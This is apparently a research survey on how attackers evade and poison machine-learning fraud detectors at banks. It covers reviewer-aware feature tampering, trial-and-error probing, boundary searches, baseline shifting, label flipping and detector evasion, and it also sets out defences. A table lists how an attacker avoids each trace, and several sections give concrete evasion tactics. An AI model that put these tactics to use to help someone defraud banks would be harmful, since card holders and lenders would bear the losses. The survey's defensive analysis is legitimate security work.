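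### Avoiding the fields that reviewers read

A suspicious transaction may also have to pass a human reviewer. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) designed attacks that take this reviewer into account. Their main experiment used 1,000 German loan applications, and they treated the risky ones as fraud. They assumed that a reviewer would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields and that the applicant could not change four of them, including age and credit history.

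The attack looks for an altered application that the model accepts and that stays close to the original. Cartella and colleagues changed the definition of "close" by giving each field a weight:

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

Here h is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they do not, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. If α = β = 1, a field with an importance of 0.8 has a weight of 1.8 when reviewers check it and 0.2 when they do not. The attack avoids changing fields with a high weight, so it tends to change fields that matter to the model but that reviewers ignore.

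With one attack method, this reduced the number of changes to checked fields from 592 to 214 over 82 applications. When the researchers also froze the four uneditable fields, the number rose slightly to 228. The weights helped less with two other methods, reducing the changes from 554 to 465 and from 159 to 133. All three methods still got every application accepted.

If a field strongly influences the score but never appears on the reviewer's screen, an attacker can alter it with little risk. Defenders could remove some of that advantage by showing reviewers the fields that contributed most to a low score.

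The attack worked much less well against a real system. Cartella and colleagues prepared 44 modified fraudulent transactions on a surrogate model, then submitted them to a fraud detector in production. The detector scored 35 of them lower than the originals but automatically accepted only 6. The researchers do not describe the system for confidentiality reasons, so it is hard to tell how far the result applies to payments.

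Fraudsters may not need to deceive reviewers at all. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators see only the few transactions that the automatic system scores as most suspicious. If a payment scores low enough for automatic approval, it doesn't matter how odd it would look to a reviewer. Disguise matters mainly for payments that score in the review band, which was 0.3 to 0.9 in the earlier example.

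### Learning from refusals

Lunghi and colleagues also doubt that many card fraudsters can read their victims' transaction histories, because stealing or cloning a card is much easier than putting malware on its owner's device. Their attack, FRAUD-RLA, therefore learns by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. A program chooses values for the transaction fields it controls, submits the transaction and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not. It then adjusts its choices to make acceptance more likely. The attack has no separate testing phase, so every query is also an attempted fraud.

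The researchers ran the attack on simulated card transactions against a random forest and a neural network. In the easiest setting for the attacker, the program controlled every feature. In the hardest, it could neither see nor change the features computed from the customer's or the payment terminal's history. The table gives the share of all attempts since the start that succeeded.

| Detector | Features outside the attacker's control | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
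|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | None | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | Customer and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | None | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | Customer and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The first row means about 255 refusals in the first 300 attempts, 630 in the first 1,000 and 1,000 in all 4,000. A bank would see a burst of refusals that thinned out as the program learned. The pattern in the last row would be much harder to notice, with about 60 refusals in the first 300 attempts and only about 60 more in the next 3,700. The simulated system also blocks the card when it refuses a payment, so the refusals would involve many different cards. To connect them, a bank would have to notice that the attempts are similar in the fields the attacker chooses, such as the amount.

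In the second row, the attacker learned almost nothing from 4,000 attempts. That supports the idea that a history outside the attacker's control makes evasion difficult, but the neural network's results show that such a history is not enough on its own. The two models caught almost the same share of ordinary fraud, 82% and 81%, so a bank could not have predicted the difference in their results under attack from their usual test scores.

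The simulation favored the attacker. It answered every attempt immediately, set no limit on the number of attempts and left out categorical fields such as merchant type. Half of the transactions in the detectors' data were fraudulent, a far higher share than in real traffic. Lunghi and colleagues do not consider the current form of FRAUD-RLA usable against a real system.

### Records that could not exist

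Perhaps the simplest check for a crafted transaction is whether its values make sense together. Transactions crafted with attack methods from image recognition often fail this check. When Cartella and colleagues used one such method without restrictions, 87% of the values it produced were unrealistic, such as a yes-or-no field with a value between 0 and 1. Signs of crafting can also appear across a whole batch of records. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), the same method produced roughly 800 records for each category of one field, which was nothing like the original distribution.

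Whether a validity check stops evasion depends on whether the attacker knows the rules. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested this on four public datasets, including loans from Lending Club and online card payments from a collection called IEEE-CIS. The loan data concern default rather than payment fraud, but they contain a useful example of a rule that links several fields:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

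A loan's monthly instalment depends on its amount, its monthly interest rate and the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 but doesn't change the instalment, the record is inconsistent, because the instalment should now be $315.54.

Zeng and colleagues ran the same attack under three protocols, the last of which has two versions:

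- Protocol A lets the attack change any feature and does not check the result.
- Protocol B uses the same attack and afterwards throws away the invalid records.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment.
- Protocol C2 also freezes the fields that a real attacker could not change, such as a borrower's credit-bureau record.

The attacker had full access to a neural network but could make only small changes. The table shows the number of valid records whose prediction changed after the attack, averaged over three runs.

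| Data | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Under protocol C2, the attack on the loan model made 2,832.3 successful changes, and the lender's validity check would have caught none of them. A lender that tested the check under protocol B would wrongly conclude that almost no attack could succeed, because the count there is low only because the attack is clumsy. Both counts include any change of prediction, not just frauds that passed.

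On the loan data, freezing fields increased the number of valid successes. C1 and C2 each changed roughly 2,830 predictions, a figure obtained by dividing the number of valid successes by the share of changed predictions that were valid. Under C1, about a quarter of those records still broke some other rule. Freezing the fields prevented these violations, and the attacker could still change about as many predictions because borrowers control much of the information the model relies on.

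Attackers don't need to invent this technique, because *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists several published methods that build such rules into an attack. Cartella and colleagues also did this, and reduced the share of unrealistic values to zero while keeping a 100% success rate.

In payments, the bank computes the aggregated features itself, so a customer's raw fields cannot make them contradict one another. An impossible record is therefore likely to come from a software fault or from somebody with access to the bank's systems who is writing directly to the model's inputs. Carminati and colleagues tested this kind of insider attack separately, using methods from image recognition. Two of the three methods fooled the neural network they were built on in over 98% of cases, but only 16.1% of the resulting records also fooled a random forest, and the attacks had to make large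 changes to the features.

### Unusual values and the limits of clipping

A bank might also look for values that are possible but extreme. Zeng and colleagues tested a simple defence of this type, z-score clipping, which pulls back any value more than three standard deviations from the training-data average before the model scores the record.

Clipping did not help. The attack could move a standardised feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so it did not need to produce extreme values. The next table shows results under protocol C2, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is closely related to average precision; higher values are better.

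| Data | No defence | Clipping | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.577 |

The model did worse with clipping than with no defence on the two payment datasets, possibly because clipping also removed useful information about genuine extreme values. The experiment did not test an alarm for extreme values, but such an alarm would have the same weakness against small changes. FRAUD-RLA also worked against a rule that rejected transactions with extreme values, since its program could learn to stay within the permitted range.

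Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, in line with the results from Taobao. It makes evasion harder, but it does not show an investigator when evasion has taken place. It protects against the attacks that the trainer thought of, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated attacks do not fully reflect real borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks.

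### Scores just below the threshold

An attacker who wants to steal as much as possible will look for the largest payment that the bank still approves. Some attack algorithms also end near the limit of what the model accepts. The Boundary attack, one of several that Cartella and colleagues adapted, starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it towards the original fraud until the decision is about to change. Such a campaign could leave unusually many scores just below the threshold.

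A bank can look for such bunching on the day it happens. Suppose the invented bank approves payments that score up to 0.3, and on a normal day 1,200 payments score between 0.29 and 0.30. Chance would typically move that count by about 35 in either direction. An extra 150 payments would stand out, but an extra 20 would not, and those 20 would be even harder to see in drift statistics for all million payments. The bank should compare the count with those from earlier days rather than expect scores to form a smooth curve, because tree-based models often give the same score to many similar payments.

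Attackers can easily avoid this bunching of scores just below the threshold by leaving a margin. In one of Cartella and colleagues' examples, changing a single field lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127, well below the threshold of 0.192. They plan to aim for even lower scores to improve the chance that an attack developed on a surrogate will work on the real system. An attacker who rehearses offline knows only the surrogate's threshold, so the real scores may be scattered. FRAUD-RLA gets the same reward for every accepted transaction, so nothing keeps its scores near the threshold. At Ant International, the threshold moves with the traffic, so the scores have no fixed line to bunch under.

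A model can reach the same score for two payments in different ways. In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) examine the predictions of the individual trees in a model. A crafted transaction may get an ordinary score from an unusual combination of these predictions. The method needs no second model and works with the kinds of tree-based model common in fraud detection. It may be harder to evade than a check on the final score, since a surrogate does not reveal what the individual trees in the bank's model will predict.

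### An ordinary amount to an unfamiliar account

The customer in the earlier example made payments of €40, €65 and €75 in the past seven days. A thief who has read her history could send €70 instead of €300, at a time when she often pays bills. Her seven-day mean would rise only from €60 to €62.50. But the recipient would still be new, and if the thief connected from another device, the network might be new as well. Only the fields under the thief's control would fit the customer.

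This mismatch is a better trace than an impossible value because the thief cannot remove it by learning the bank's rules. Malware that takes over the victim's own session can hide the change of network, but the money still has to reach an account the criminals can use. But honest customers produce the same pattern whenever they pay a new plumber. Carminati and colleagues' random forest had inputs that marked new recipients and summarised earlier use of the internet address, and it still missed about 60% of the crafted payments.

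How much the mismatch helps depends on how heavily the model relies on fields the attacker cannot change. In FraudBench's IEEE-CIS results, freezing those fields reduced the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The model's performance under attack was then 0.412, close to its 0.433 on unaltered data. Lunghi and colleagues found a similar effect with attacks that imitated genuine transactions instead of learning by trial. Their best imitation fooled the random forest 86% of the time when the attacker controlled every feature, but only 26% of the time when the attacker could not alter the customer's and the terminal's histories.

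Many real fraudsters may not try to imitate the cardholder's spending. Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most fraudsters seemed to ignore the cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. So if the amounts and times of fraudulent payments closely match each victim's habits, the bank has some reason to suspect an attacker with access to transaction histories. The bank would only notice the match after the victims complained, because at first such payments look like the customers' own.

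### Traces that survive a careful attack

An attacker who knows about the traces described so far can avoid most of them with little effort.

| Trace | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|
| Impossible or contradictory values | Build the rules into the attack |
| Extreme values | Make smaller changes |
| An account with no history | Add a modest amount of activity |
| Scores just below the threshold | Leave a margin |
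| A run of refusals | Rehearse on a surrogate, if transaction data are available |

These checks are still worth running because they take little effort and the Taobao figures suggest that careless fraud is common. But a bank that finds none of these traces has learned little about whether a careful attacker is active.

The unfamiliar recipient is harder to avoid, and it is more informative when the bank compares payments across customers. Carminati and colleagues' detectors computed their aggregated features from each customer's own payments. Lunghi and colleagues note that some card-fraud systems also use the history of the terminal, which a fraudster could manipulate only by controlling the terminal too. A bank could similarly use the history of accounts that receive transfers. If ten customers each send about €70 to an account that none of them has paid before, each payment may look normal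 for its sender, but the bank can see the sudden rise in new payers. A newly opened business would look similar, so the pattern is a reason to investigate the account, not proof of fraud.

Repeated thefts from the same victim also increase the risk of discovery. Against the random forest, the attacker with the least knowledge submitted an average of about 12 payments per victim in the €2,500 strategy, and the bank detected 93% of the campaigns. In the €15,000 strategy, the attacker averaged between three and four payments per victim, and the bank detected 68%. The evasion rate per payment was almost the same, at 63% and 62% respectively. Once one payment raises an alarm, the bank can review earlier payments from that account, including those it approved, and correct their labels before they enter the training data as legitimate.

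An attacker can avoid both traces by stealing only once from each victim and using a different receiving account each time. That limits the profit and requires a steady supply of new accounts, but the bank may have no evidence of the fraud until a victim complains.

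## Third view: poisoning shows in the labels and the retrained model

A stolen payment that nobody disputes stays labeled legitimate in the bank's records, and the model learns from it at the next retraining. According to the third view, these records are the best place to look for poisoning, because an attacker cannot change the model without first changing something the bank stores. The bank can also return to the records later, when complaints and chargebacks have shown that some labels are wrong.

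### Four routes

| Route | What the attacker does | What becomes wrong | Where a trace may appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected fraud | Gets a fraudulent payment approved | The payment counts as legitimate in the training data | A late dispute contradicts the label |
| False feedback | Disputes honest payments or vouches for fraudulent ones | Labels from customers or analysts | Many labels come from a few accounts or from new ones |
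| Pipeline tampering | Alters records inside the bank's systems | Labels or features, in either direction | Two copies of the same record disagree |
| Baseline shifting | Adds payments to a customer's history | The customer's counts, sums and averages | Recent, unconfirmed payments account for the change |

Undetected fraud adds false labels to the training data even when nobody is trying to poison the model, and the fraudster needs no access to that data. The invented bank misses 600 frauds a day, so its recent data always contain some mislabelled fraud. A bank should therefore look for an increase in mislabelled fraud, or a cluster of it around one recipient or device.

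False feedback can come from people with no interest in the model. A customer who disputes a payment she made, hoping for a refund, adds a false fraud label. A group that did the same from many accounts could teach the model to flag a type of genuine payment. A thief who controls the victim's phone could get fraud labeled as genuine by answering "yes" when the bank asks whether a payment was genuine.

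The attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, mentioned earlier, were of this kind. Google has reported that spammers tried to skew the user feedback that trains the filter. This is good evidence that attackers will target the feedback of a live system, but weaker evidence about banks. Marking an email takes a spammer almost no effort, whereas a false dispute requires an account, a completed payment and a claim that somebody may check.

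Pipeline tampering requires access to the bank's systems, probably through an employee or a stolen login. It gives the attacker the most freedom, because they can change labels that customers and analysts got right.

### Shifting a baseline without retraining

Baseline shifting works even if the bank never retrains. Suppose a customer made ten payments in the past month, five of €45 and five of €75. Their mean is €60 and their standard deviation is €15. The bank uses a simple rule that flags any amount more than three standard deviations above the customer's monthly mean, so the limit is €105. A thief takes over the account and keeps each payment just below the limit.

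| Theft | Amount | Mean before it | Standard deviation before it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €60 | €15 | €105 |
| 2 | €115 | €64 | €18 | €119 |
| 3 | €135 | €68 | €23 | €136 |
| 4 | €155 | €73 | €28 | €157 |
| 5 | €180 | €79 | €34 | €182 |

The limit has risen by almost three quarters, although the rule is the same. Going back to an earlier version of the model would not help, because it would use the same inflated averages. The bank has to remove the stolen payments from the customer's history and recompute the features.

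To detect the shift, a bank could compute each baseline twice, once from all recent payments and once from only those the customer has had time to dispute. A large gap between the two would be worth investigating. A customer who has just moved house would produce the same gap, so the bank should also check whether the new payments go to unfamiliar recipients.

### Eight weeks of theft and retraining

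The surrogate attack by Carminati and colleagues ended once the bank had approved or flagged the payments. Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, extended it over two months in which the bank kept retraining. They describe their work as the first on poisoning attacks in fraud detection. The attack is a loop:

1. As in the earlier attack, the attacker uses the victim's history to draft a payment and tests it on a surrogate model. If the surrogate rejects it, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, and gives up when the amount is too small to be worth stealing.
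2. The attacker submits the payments that the surrogate accepts. If the bank flags one, it puts the account on hold and the attacker loses that victim. If the bank approves it, the payment enters the training data as legitimate.
3. The attacker waits for the bank to retrain and starts again with more and larger payments.

The first pass through the loop is ordinary evasion. From the second pass on, the attacker faces a model that may have learned from the earlier thefts. The bank creates the false labels by mistake, without the attacker altering any.

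Paladini and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector and has only some of the victims' past payments and an old set of bank transactions. The gray-box attacker also knows the model's input features and its retraining schedule. The white-box attacker knows everything, so the surrogate is an exact copy of the bank's model.

The attacker could also be more or less patient. In each round, the conservative strategy increased the amount by 75% and the number of payments by 40%. The greedy strategy increased them by 175% and 25%, and a medium strategy lay in between. All three capped the increase in amount, from €2,500 for the conservative strategy to €5,000 for the greedy one.

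As in the study by Carminati and colleagues, the attacker trained the surrogate on older payments than the bank's detectors used, and most of the frauds in the training data were synthetic. Fraud made up about 1% of the total. Each simulation had 30 victims, and the detectors retrained every week or every two weeks. The next table covers the black-box and gray-box attackers when the detectors retrained every two weeks. The amounts are totals for the 30 victims, averaged over three simulations.

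| Detector | Victims for whom the bank caught a fraud | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84–91% | €41,995–€105,473 |
| Active learning | 83–90% | €46,622–€62,549 |
| XGBoost | 62–77% | €117,235–€264,530 |
| Support vector machine (a model that separates the classes with a boundary) | 57–67% | €187,034–€349,876 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | €217,882–€310,000 |
| Logistic regression | 53–70% | €188,065–€388,342 |

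Paladini and colleagues summarise the detection rates as 55% to 91%, though the lowest rate in their results is slightly below 55%. Even where detection rates were highest, the bank often approved several frauds against a victim before flagging one, which was too late to prevent large thefts. Attackers who knew the features and the retraining schedule had no consistent advantage. The white-box attacker was never caught and stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231.

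The attacks used very little poison. In the black-box and gray-box simulations, the bank accepted 1.1 to 2.4 stolen payments per 10,000 transactions in the dataset, or roughly 55 to 114 among 476,000. A bank that watched the overall share of fraud labels in its training data would have seen no change worth investigating.

The simulation probably overstates how long such an attack could last, because it assumes that the bank protects a victim only when its detector flags a fraud. No customer complains in eight weeks, although the average loss per victim is between about €1,400 and €12,900. A real victim might well notice, and a single complaint would stop the thefts from that account and let the bank correct the labels.

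It is also unclear how much the retraining contributed. The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week, but the attacker planned to steal more in each round anyway, and every accepted payment shifted the victim's baseline. A comparison with a detector that never retrained would have separated these effects, but Paladini and colleagues compared only weekly retraining with retraining every two weeks. In most cases the schedule made no substantial difference. Against the neural network, however, the white-box attacker stole between €728,843 and €913,697 with weekly retraining, almost twice as much as with the two-week schedule.

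In another respect, the simulation made the attack harder, because the detectors flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of legitimate payments. At the invented bank, even the lower rate would mean almost 44,000 false alarms a day instead of 4,990. A bank with a normal alert budget would have to flag fewer payments and would probably miss more thefts.

*Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, a master's thesis by Ventura from the same university, suggests that a more careful attacker could do better still. Ventura combined several models into one surrogate and let the attacker change more fields, including the internet address. In the gray-box setting, detection rates fell to between 0% and 50%, compared with more than 58% in every gray-box case of an earlier thesis. Raising only the payment amounts worked better than raising the number of payments, which was harder to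 hide. Ventura's attacks used 15 victims instead of 30, so the amounts stolen are not directly comparable with those of Paladini and colleagues.

### Imitation thefts and outlier filters

Paladini and colleagues' countermeasure prepares the model for a thief's first payment. Before each retraining, the bank takes random honest payments and turns them into imitation thefts. It keeps the amount and time, which a thief would copy from the victim, and changes what a thief cannot easily copy, such as the recipient and the connection. In one example, the imitation of a €3,100 payment to an Italian account goes to a Spanish account instead, over a different network and without confirmation by text message. The bank scores these imitations with a preliminary model, keeps those the model accepts as honest, labels them as fraud and trains the final model on them.

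The researchers compared this method with two anomaly detectors that remove unusual examples before training. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and reproduces other data poorly. The second measured how far each example was from a sample of the other examples. The table shows how each defence changed the amount the black-box attacker stole, averaged over the three strategies.

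| Detector | Imitation thefts | Autoencoder | Distance from a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −5% | +30% |
| Random forest | −93% | +46% | +25% |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −19% | +11% |
| Logistic regression | −75% | +13% | −3% |
| Neural network | −57% | −15% | +11% |
| Active learning | −6% | +17% | +7% |

The anomaly detectors brought no consistent benefit, and Paladini and colleagues attribute the variation in results to the random choice of victims. Outlier removal fails because the thief has designed each payment to look normal. The customer who paid €40, €65 and €75 last week might send €300 to a plumber while a thief sends €70 from her account. A filter for unusual amounts would then remove the honest payment and keep the fraudulent one.

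In the black-box and gray-box tests with retraining every two weeks, imitation thefts reduced losses in 35 of the 36 combinations of detector, attacker knowledge and strategy. In five of them, the attacker stole nothing. The paper's introduction gives the cuts in the less favourable cases as 31.89% to 95.55%, but in the detailed results 31.89% is an increase, from one test of the active-learning detector, and the smallest cut is 12.84%. Against the white-box attacker, imitation thefts cut losses by 18% to 84%, although the bank still caught none of the attacker's thefts.

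The drawback was that false positives rose by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the detector. At the invented bank, the 4,990 daily false alarms would rise to between about 5,660 and 9,120.

The countermeasure mostly prevents poisoning by blocking the first theft. Paladini and colleagues found that it was much less effective against an attacker who had already got a payment through. It also relies on the bank's training data being clean before the attack began. A bank that suspects its data are already contaminated therefore needs a way to find the contamination in the labels or in the model's behaviour.

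### When somebody flips the labels

An attacker who can edit labels directly doesn't have to get a payment past the model first. Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, tested label flipping on a dataset of one million insurance claims. They trained one random forest on the correct labels and another after flipping 5% of the labels at random. Recall fell from 88% to 47%, so the second model missed more than half of the fraudulent claims.

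The amount of poison that caused this drop is unclear, because one passage describes flipping 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and another describes flipping 5% of the fraud labels. At the invented bank, the first version would record 49,900 legitimate payments a day as frauds and hide 100 real frauds. The daily count of recorded frauds would jump from 2,000 to 51,800, which would be obvious. The second version would only reduce the count from 2,000 to 1,900, which might pass for a quiet day. But 95% of the frauds in the training data would still have correct labels, so such a large loss of recall would be surprising.

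The published results are also inconsistent. With a recall of 47% and the reported false-positive rate of 2.8%, accuracy would be the reported 74.5% only if about 45% of the claims were fraudulent. Precision would then be about 93%, but the study reports 38%. The study supports the view that wrong labels can badly damage a fraud model, but a bank should not use its numbers to decide how much contamination to tolerate.

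An attacker can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. In their survey of financial AI, Zeng and colleagues describe an attack on a model that predicted market prices. The attacker ranked the training examples by how profitable a trade based on each would have been and flipped the labels of the worst 10%, which increased losses by more than 130%. An attacker targeting a payment model might similarly flip only the labels of frauds that used one method. The total number of fraud labels would hardly change, but the model could stop recognising that method.

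### Checking where labels come from

Many training sets label each payment with only a 0 or a 1, which hides whether the customer confirmed the payment, an analyst cleared it or nobody checked it. In the attack by Paladini and colleagues, nobody had checked any of the stolen payments that entered the training data. If the bank records the source of each label, it can give unchecked labels less weight until customers have had enough time to complain.

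This conflicts with a common way of dealing with drift. Paladini and colleagues' detectors gave recent payments more weight in training, using the formula

weight = e^(−t/k)

where t is the age of the payment in hours and k is 4,380 hours, or half a year. A two-week-old payment has a weight of 0.93 and a six-month-old one has a weight of 0.37. The newest labels, which customers have had the least time to correct, therefore have the most influence. A bank could keep this weighting for confirmed labels and delay it for the rest, although the model would then adapt more slowly to honest changes in spending.

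A full history of each label helps to reveal tampering inside the pipeline. If the bank records the time and reason for every change, it can check that each fraud label in the training data corresponds to a complaint, a chargeback or an analyst's verdict. A label that changed without any such event suggests tampering, or at least a software fault. A false dispute would pass this check, because a real customer filed it. Kure and colleagues summarise an earlier method that uses the origin and processing history of training data to filter out poison, and they note that complete histories may not always be available.

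Comparing customers' disputes with analysts' decisions can help identify false disputes. Suppose customers normally dispute 2 of every 100 payments that analysts have cleared, but for one merchant they dispute 15. The analysts may have missed well-disguised fraud, the merchant may have stopped delivering goods, or somebody may be filing false disputes. If the bank finds that most of the disputes came from accounts opened in the same week or from a handful of devices, false disputes become the most likely explanation.

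This comparison works only for payments with labels from two sources. Analysts mostly review payments with high scores, and a careful thief aims for low ones. The bank can get some of the missing labels by taking a small random sample of approved payments and either sending them to analysts or asking the customers whether they recognise them.

### Testing each new model

Labels can look normal even when a few of them have changed the model in a way that matters. A bank can test for this by running every new model on a protected reference set before release. This set contains payments with carefully checked labels. The bank never uses it for training and lets only a few people edit it.

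A reference set with 2,000 frauds would usually measure a recall of 70% to within about two percentage points. A drop like the one Kure and colleagues reported would be obvious. The attack by Paladini and colleagues probably would not show up, because it affected 30 of more than 58,000 customers. Its thefts also resembled honest payments more closely than the ordinary frauds in a reference set would.

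The bank could therefore add imitation thefts to the reference set. Paladini and colleagues used a similar set of crafted frauds to decide how many imitations to include in training. If last month's model accepted 10% of the set and the new one accepts 25%, the new model has become easier to evade, even if its overall recall hasn't fallen. The bank should keep these test cases separate from any imitations it uses for training, since a model can learn to recognise specific examples. It also has to update the set periodically because spending habits and fraud methods change.

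Comparing old and new models on the same payments can show which customers or recipients benefit from a change, but a slow attack may change the model very little from one version to the next. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes an experiment in which an attacker added a few bad examples in each round of retraining. The share of wrong predictions was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. The experiment used artificial data with only two features, so a payment model may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason to compare each new model with a much older one as well as its immediate predecessor.

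### Removing suspect examples

A bank that suspects poisoning will want to remove the poisoned examples without losing too much good data. Many automatic methods delete the training examples that the model fits worst. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested such methods against an attacker who tries to avoid standing out. They used regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a class such as fraud or legitimate.

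The attacker chooses poisoned examples that maximise

α × (the model's error) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

The attacker cares only about damage when α = 1 and mostly about stealth when α = 0.1. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculate the risk from the distance between the poisoned examples and two lines, which lie one standard error above and below the regression line for clean data. The stealthiest examples are therefore about as far from the regression line as ordinary noise.

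The researchers tested three defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. TRIM repeatedly trains on the examples that fit best and discards the others. Huber regression reduces the influence of large errors, and SEVER removes examples that pull the model in unusual directions. Against the stealthiest attack, predictions were worse with most of the defences than with none. In one illustration, TRIM discarded several genuine examples and none of the poisoned ones.

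These results do not carry over directly to fraud classifiers. The attacker in the study could choose both the features and the labels and could change a label slightly, such as by moving an interest rate by a tenth of a point. A fraud label has only two values, and a thief who works from a customer's account controls neither the label nor most of the features. The study's attacker aimed to damage predictions in general and could contribute a large share of the training data. Some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of that data, a limit hundreds of times higher than the share in the simulations by Paladini and colleagues. The tests also deliberately excluded drift, which a bank cannot exclude.

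TRIM would still be a poor choice against undetected fraud. A stolen payment enters the training data as legitimate only if the current model gave it a low score, so it already fits its false label well. The examples that fit worst, which TRIM deletes, are more likely to include new types of fraud that customers have correctly reported, and losing those would weaken the model.

A trusted set of examples offers a better starting point. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe DUTI (Debugging Using Trusted Items), a method that looks for the training examples with the greatest influence on the model's errors on a small, clean validation set. The method can therefore flag an example for its effect on the model even if the example looks normal. For a fraud model, the clean set would have to include imitation thefts, or the errors that matter might not appear in it.

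A single stolen payment among 476,000 would probably have too little influence on the model to measure. The bank could instead test whole groups, such as all payments to one recipient or all labels from one source. For each group, it would retrain the model without that group and run both models on the reference set. If the retrained model catches clearly more of the imitation thefts, the bank has good reason to keep the group out of training until somebody has checked its labels. It should repeat the test with random groups of the same size, because retraining on slightly different data can itself change the results.

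## Fourth view: no signature can be relied on

Under each of the first three views, a bank looks for one attack in one kind of record. Sceptics object that criminals combine attacks and can work around checks they know about. These sceptics think a bank should limit the damage from every attack before it tries to work out which one it faces.

### One payment, three attacks

Suppose a thief with a stolen login makes payments to a new recipient to find out how much the bank will let them send. As the bank learns more about the payments over the following weeks, the natural diagnosis changes.

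| Day | What the bank knows | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It approved €180 to a new recipient, with a score of 0.24 | An ordinary payment |
| 1 | It approved €260 to the same recipient, with a score of 0.28 | Possibly a boundary search |
| 14 | It retrained the model, with both payments labelled legitimate | Nothing unusual |
| 40 | The customer disputes both payments | Evasion, with two false labels left in the training data |

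Each payment was both a probe and a successful evasion, and from day 14 each one also poisoned the training data. Whether to call the first payment a probe or a theft depends partly on what the thief wanted from it, which no record shows.

A patient attacker could also combine probing, evasion and poisoning in one campaign. Responses to the probes would help to train a surrogate model, the surrogate would help to craft evasive payments, and the payments that nobody reported would enter the training data. Paladini and colleagues simulated the last step. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an exercise that combined some of the earlier steps. A red team, which plays the attacker to test an organisation's defences, got into a network with a valid account and copied the target model and its training data. The team crafted evasive inputs offline, submitted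 them to the live service as probes to check that they worked, and then replayed the same inputs as the real evasion attack. MITRE notes that offline preparation is difficult for defenders to counter.

This overlap weakens many signatures. For example, any successful evasion can cause a rise in late disputes about payments that the bank had labelled legitimate, whether or not the thief cares about the model. If the rise followed 60% of poisoning campaigns and 50% of campaigns that involved only evasion, it would multiply the odds of poisoning by 1.2. A bank that had considered the two equally likely would then raise its estimate of poisoning from 50% to about 55%.

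Completing the whole campaign is hard, though. Lunghi and colleagues consider surrogate attacks on card-fraud models extremely hard, because training a surrogate generally takes labelled transactions, which criminals can rarely get. Their earlier paper describes the problems with collecting labels by probing: stolen cards cost money, an approval is inconclusive because an investigator may still block the card later, and the model takes each card's history into account, so a response for one card may not hold for another. A criminal with an unlimited supply of cards could avoid much of this by using each card once, but nobody has established how many cards would be enough. Many real campaigns may therefore include only one or two stages, which would make them easier to tell apart than the sceptics suggest.

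### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

The sceptics' second argument comes mainly from image recognition, where researchers have spent years trying to detect adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers:

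- The first does not know that there is a detector.
- The second knows the detector completely, including its parameters.
- The third knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither the detector itself nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed even against the first attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the designers had. Against the second attacker, all ten failed. The method was to treat the detector as one more thing to fool. For one detector, the attack looked for the altered image x′ that minimised

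‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)]

The first term measures how far the altered image is from the original, x. The term ℓ is large while the classifier does not yet give the wrong answer, and ℓ₂ is large while the detector still flags the image. The weight c sets how much these two terms count relative to the first. The table gives results for five of the detectors.

| What the detector relies on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it completely |
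|---|---|---|
| An extra class for crafted images | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always evaded on digits, with changes 10% larger |
| The inner layers of the classifier | Caught 81% on photographs, with 28% false positives | Evaded on photographs, with changes 34% larger |
| Similarity to the training images | Worked on digits but not on photographs | Evaded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Random variation in the network's predictions | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Evaded 98% of the time, with changes about five times larger on photographs |
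| Blurring the image first | Neutralised 80% of the weaker crafted images | Evaded with no larger changes |

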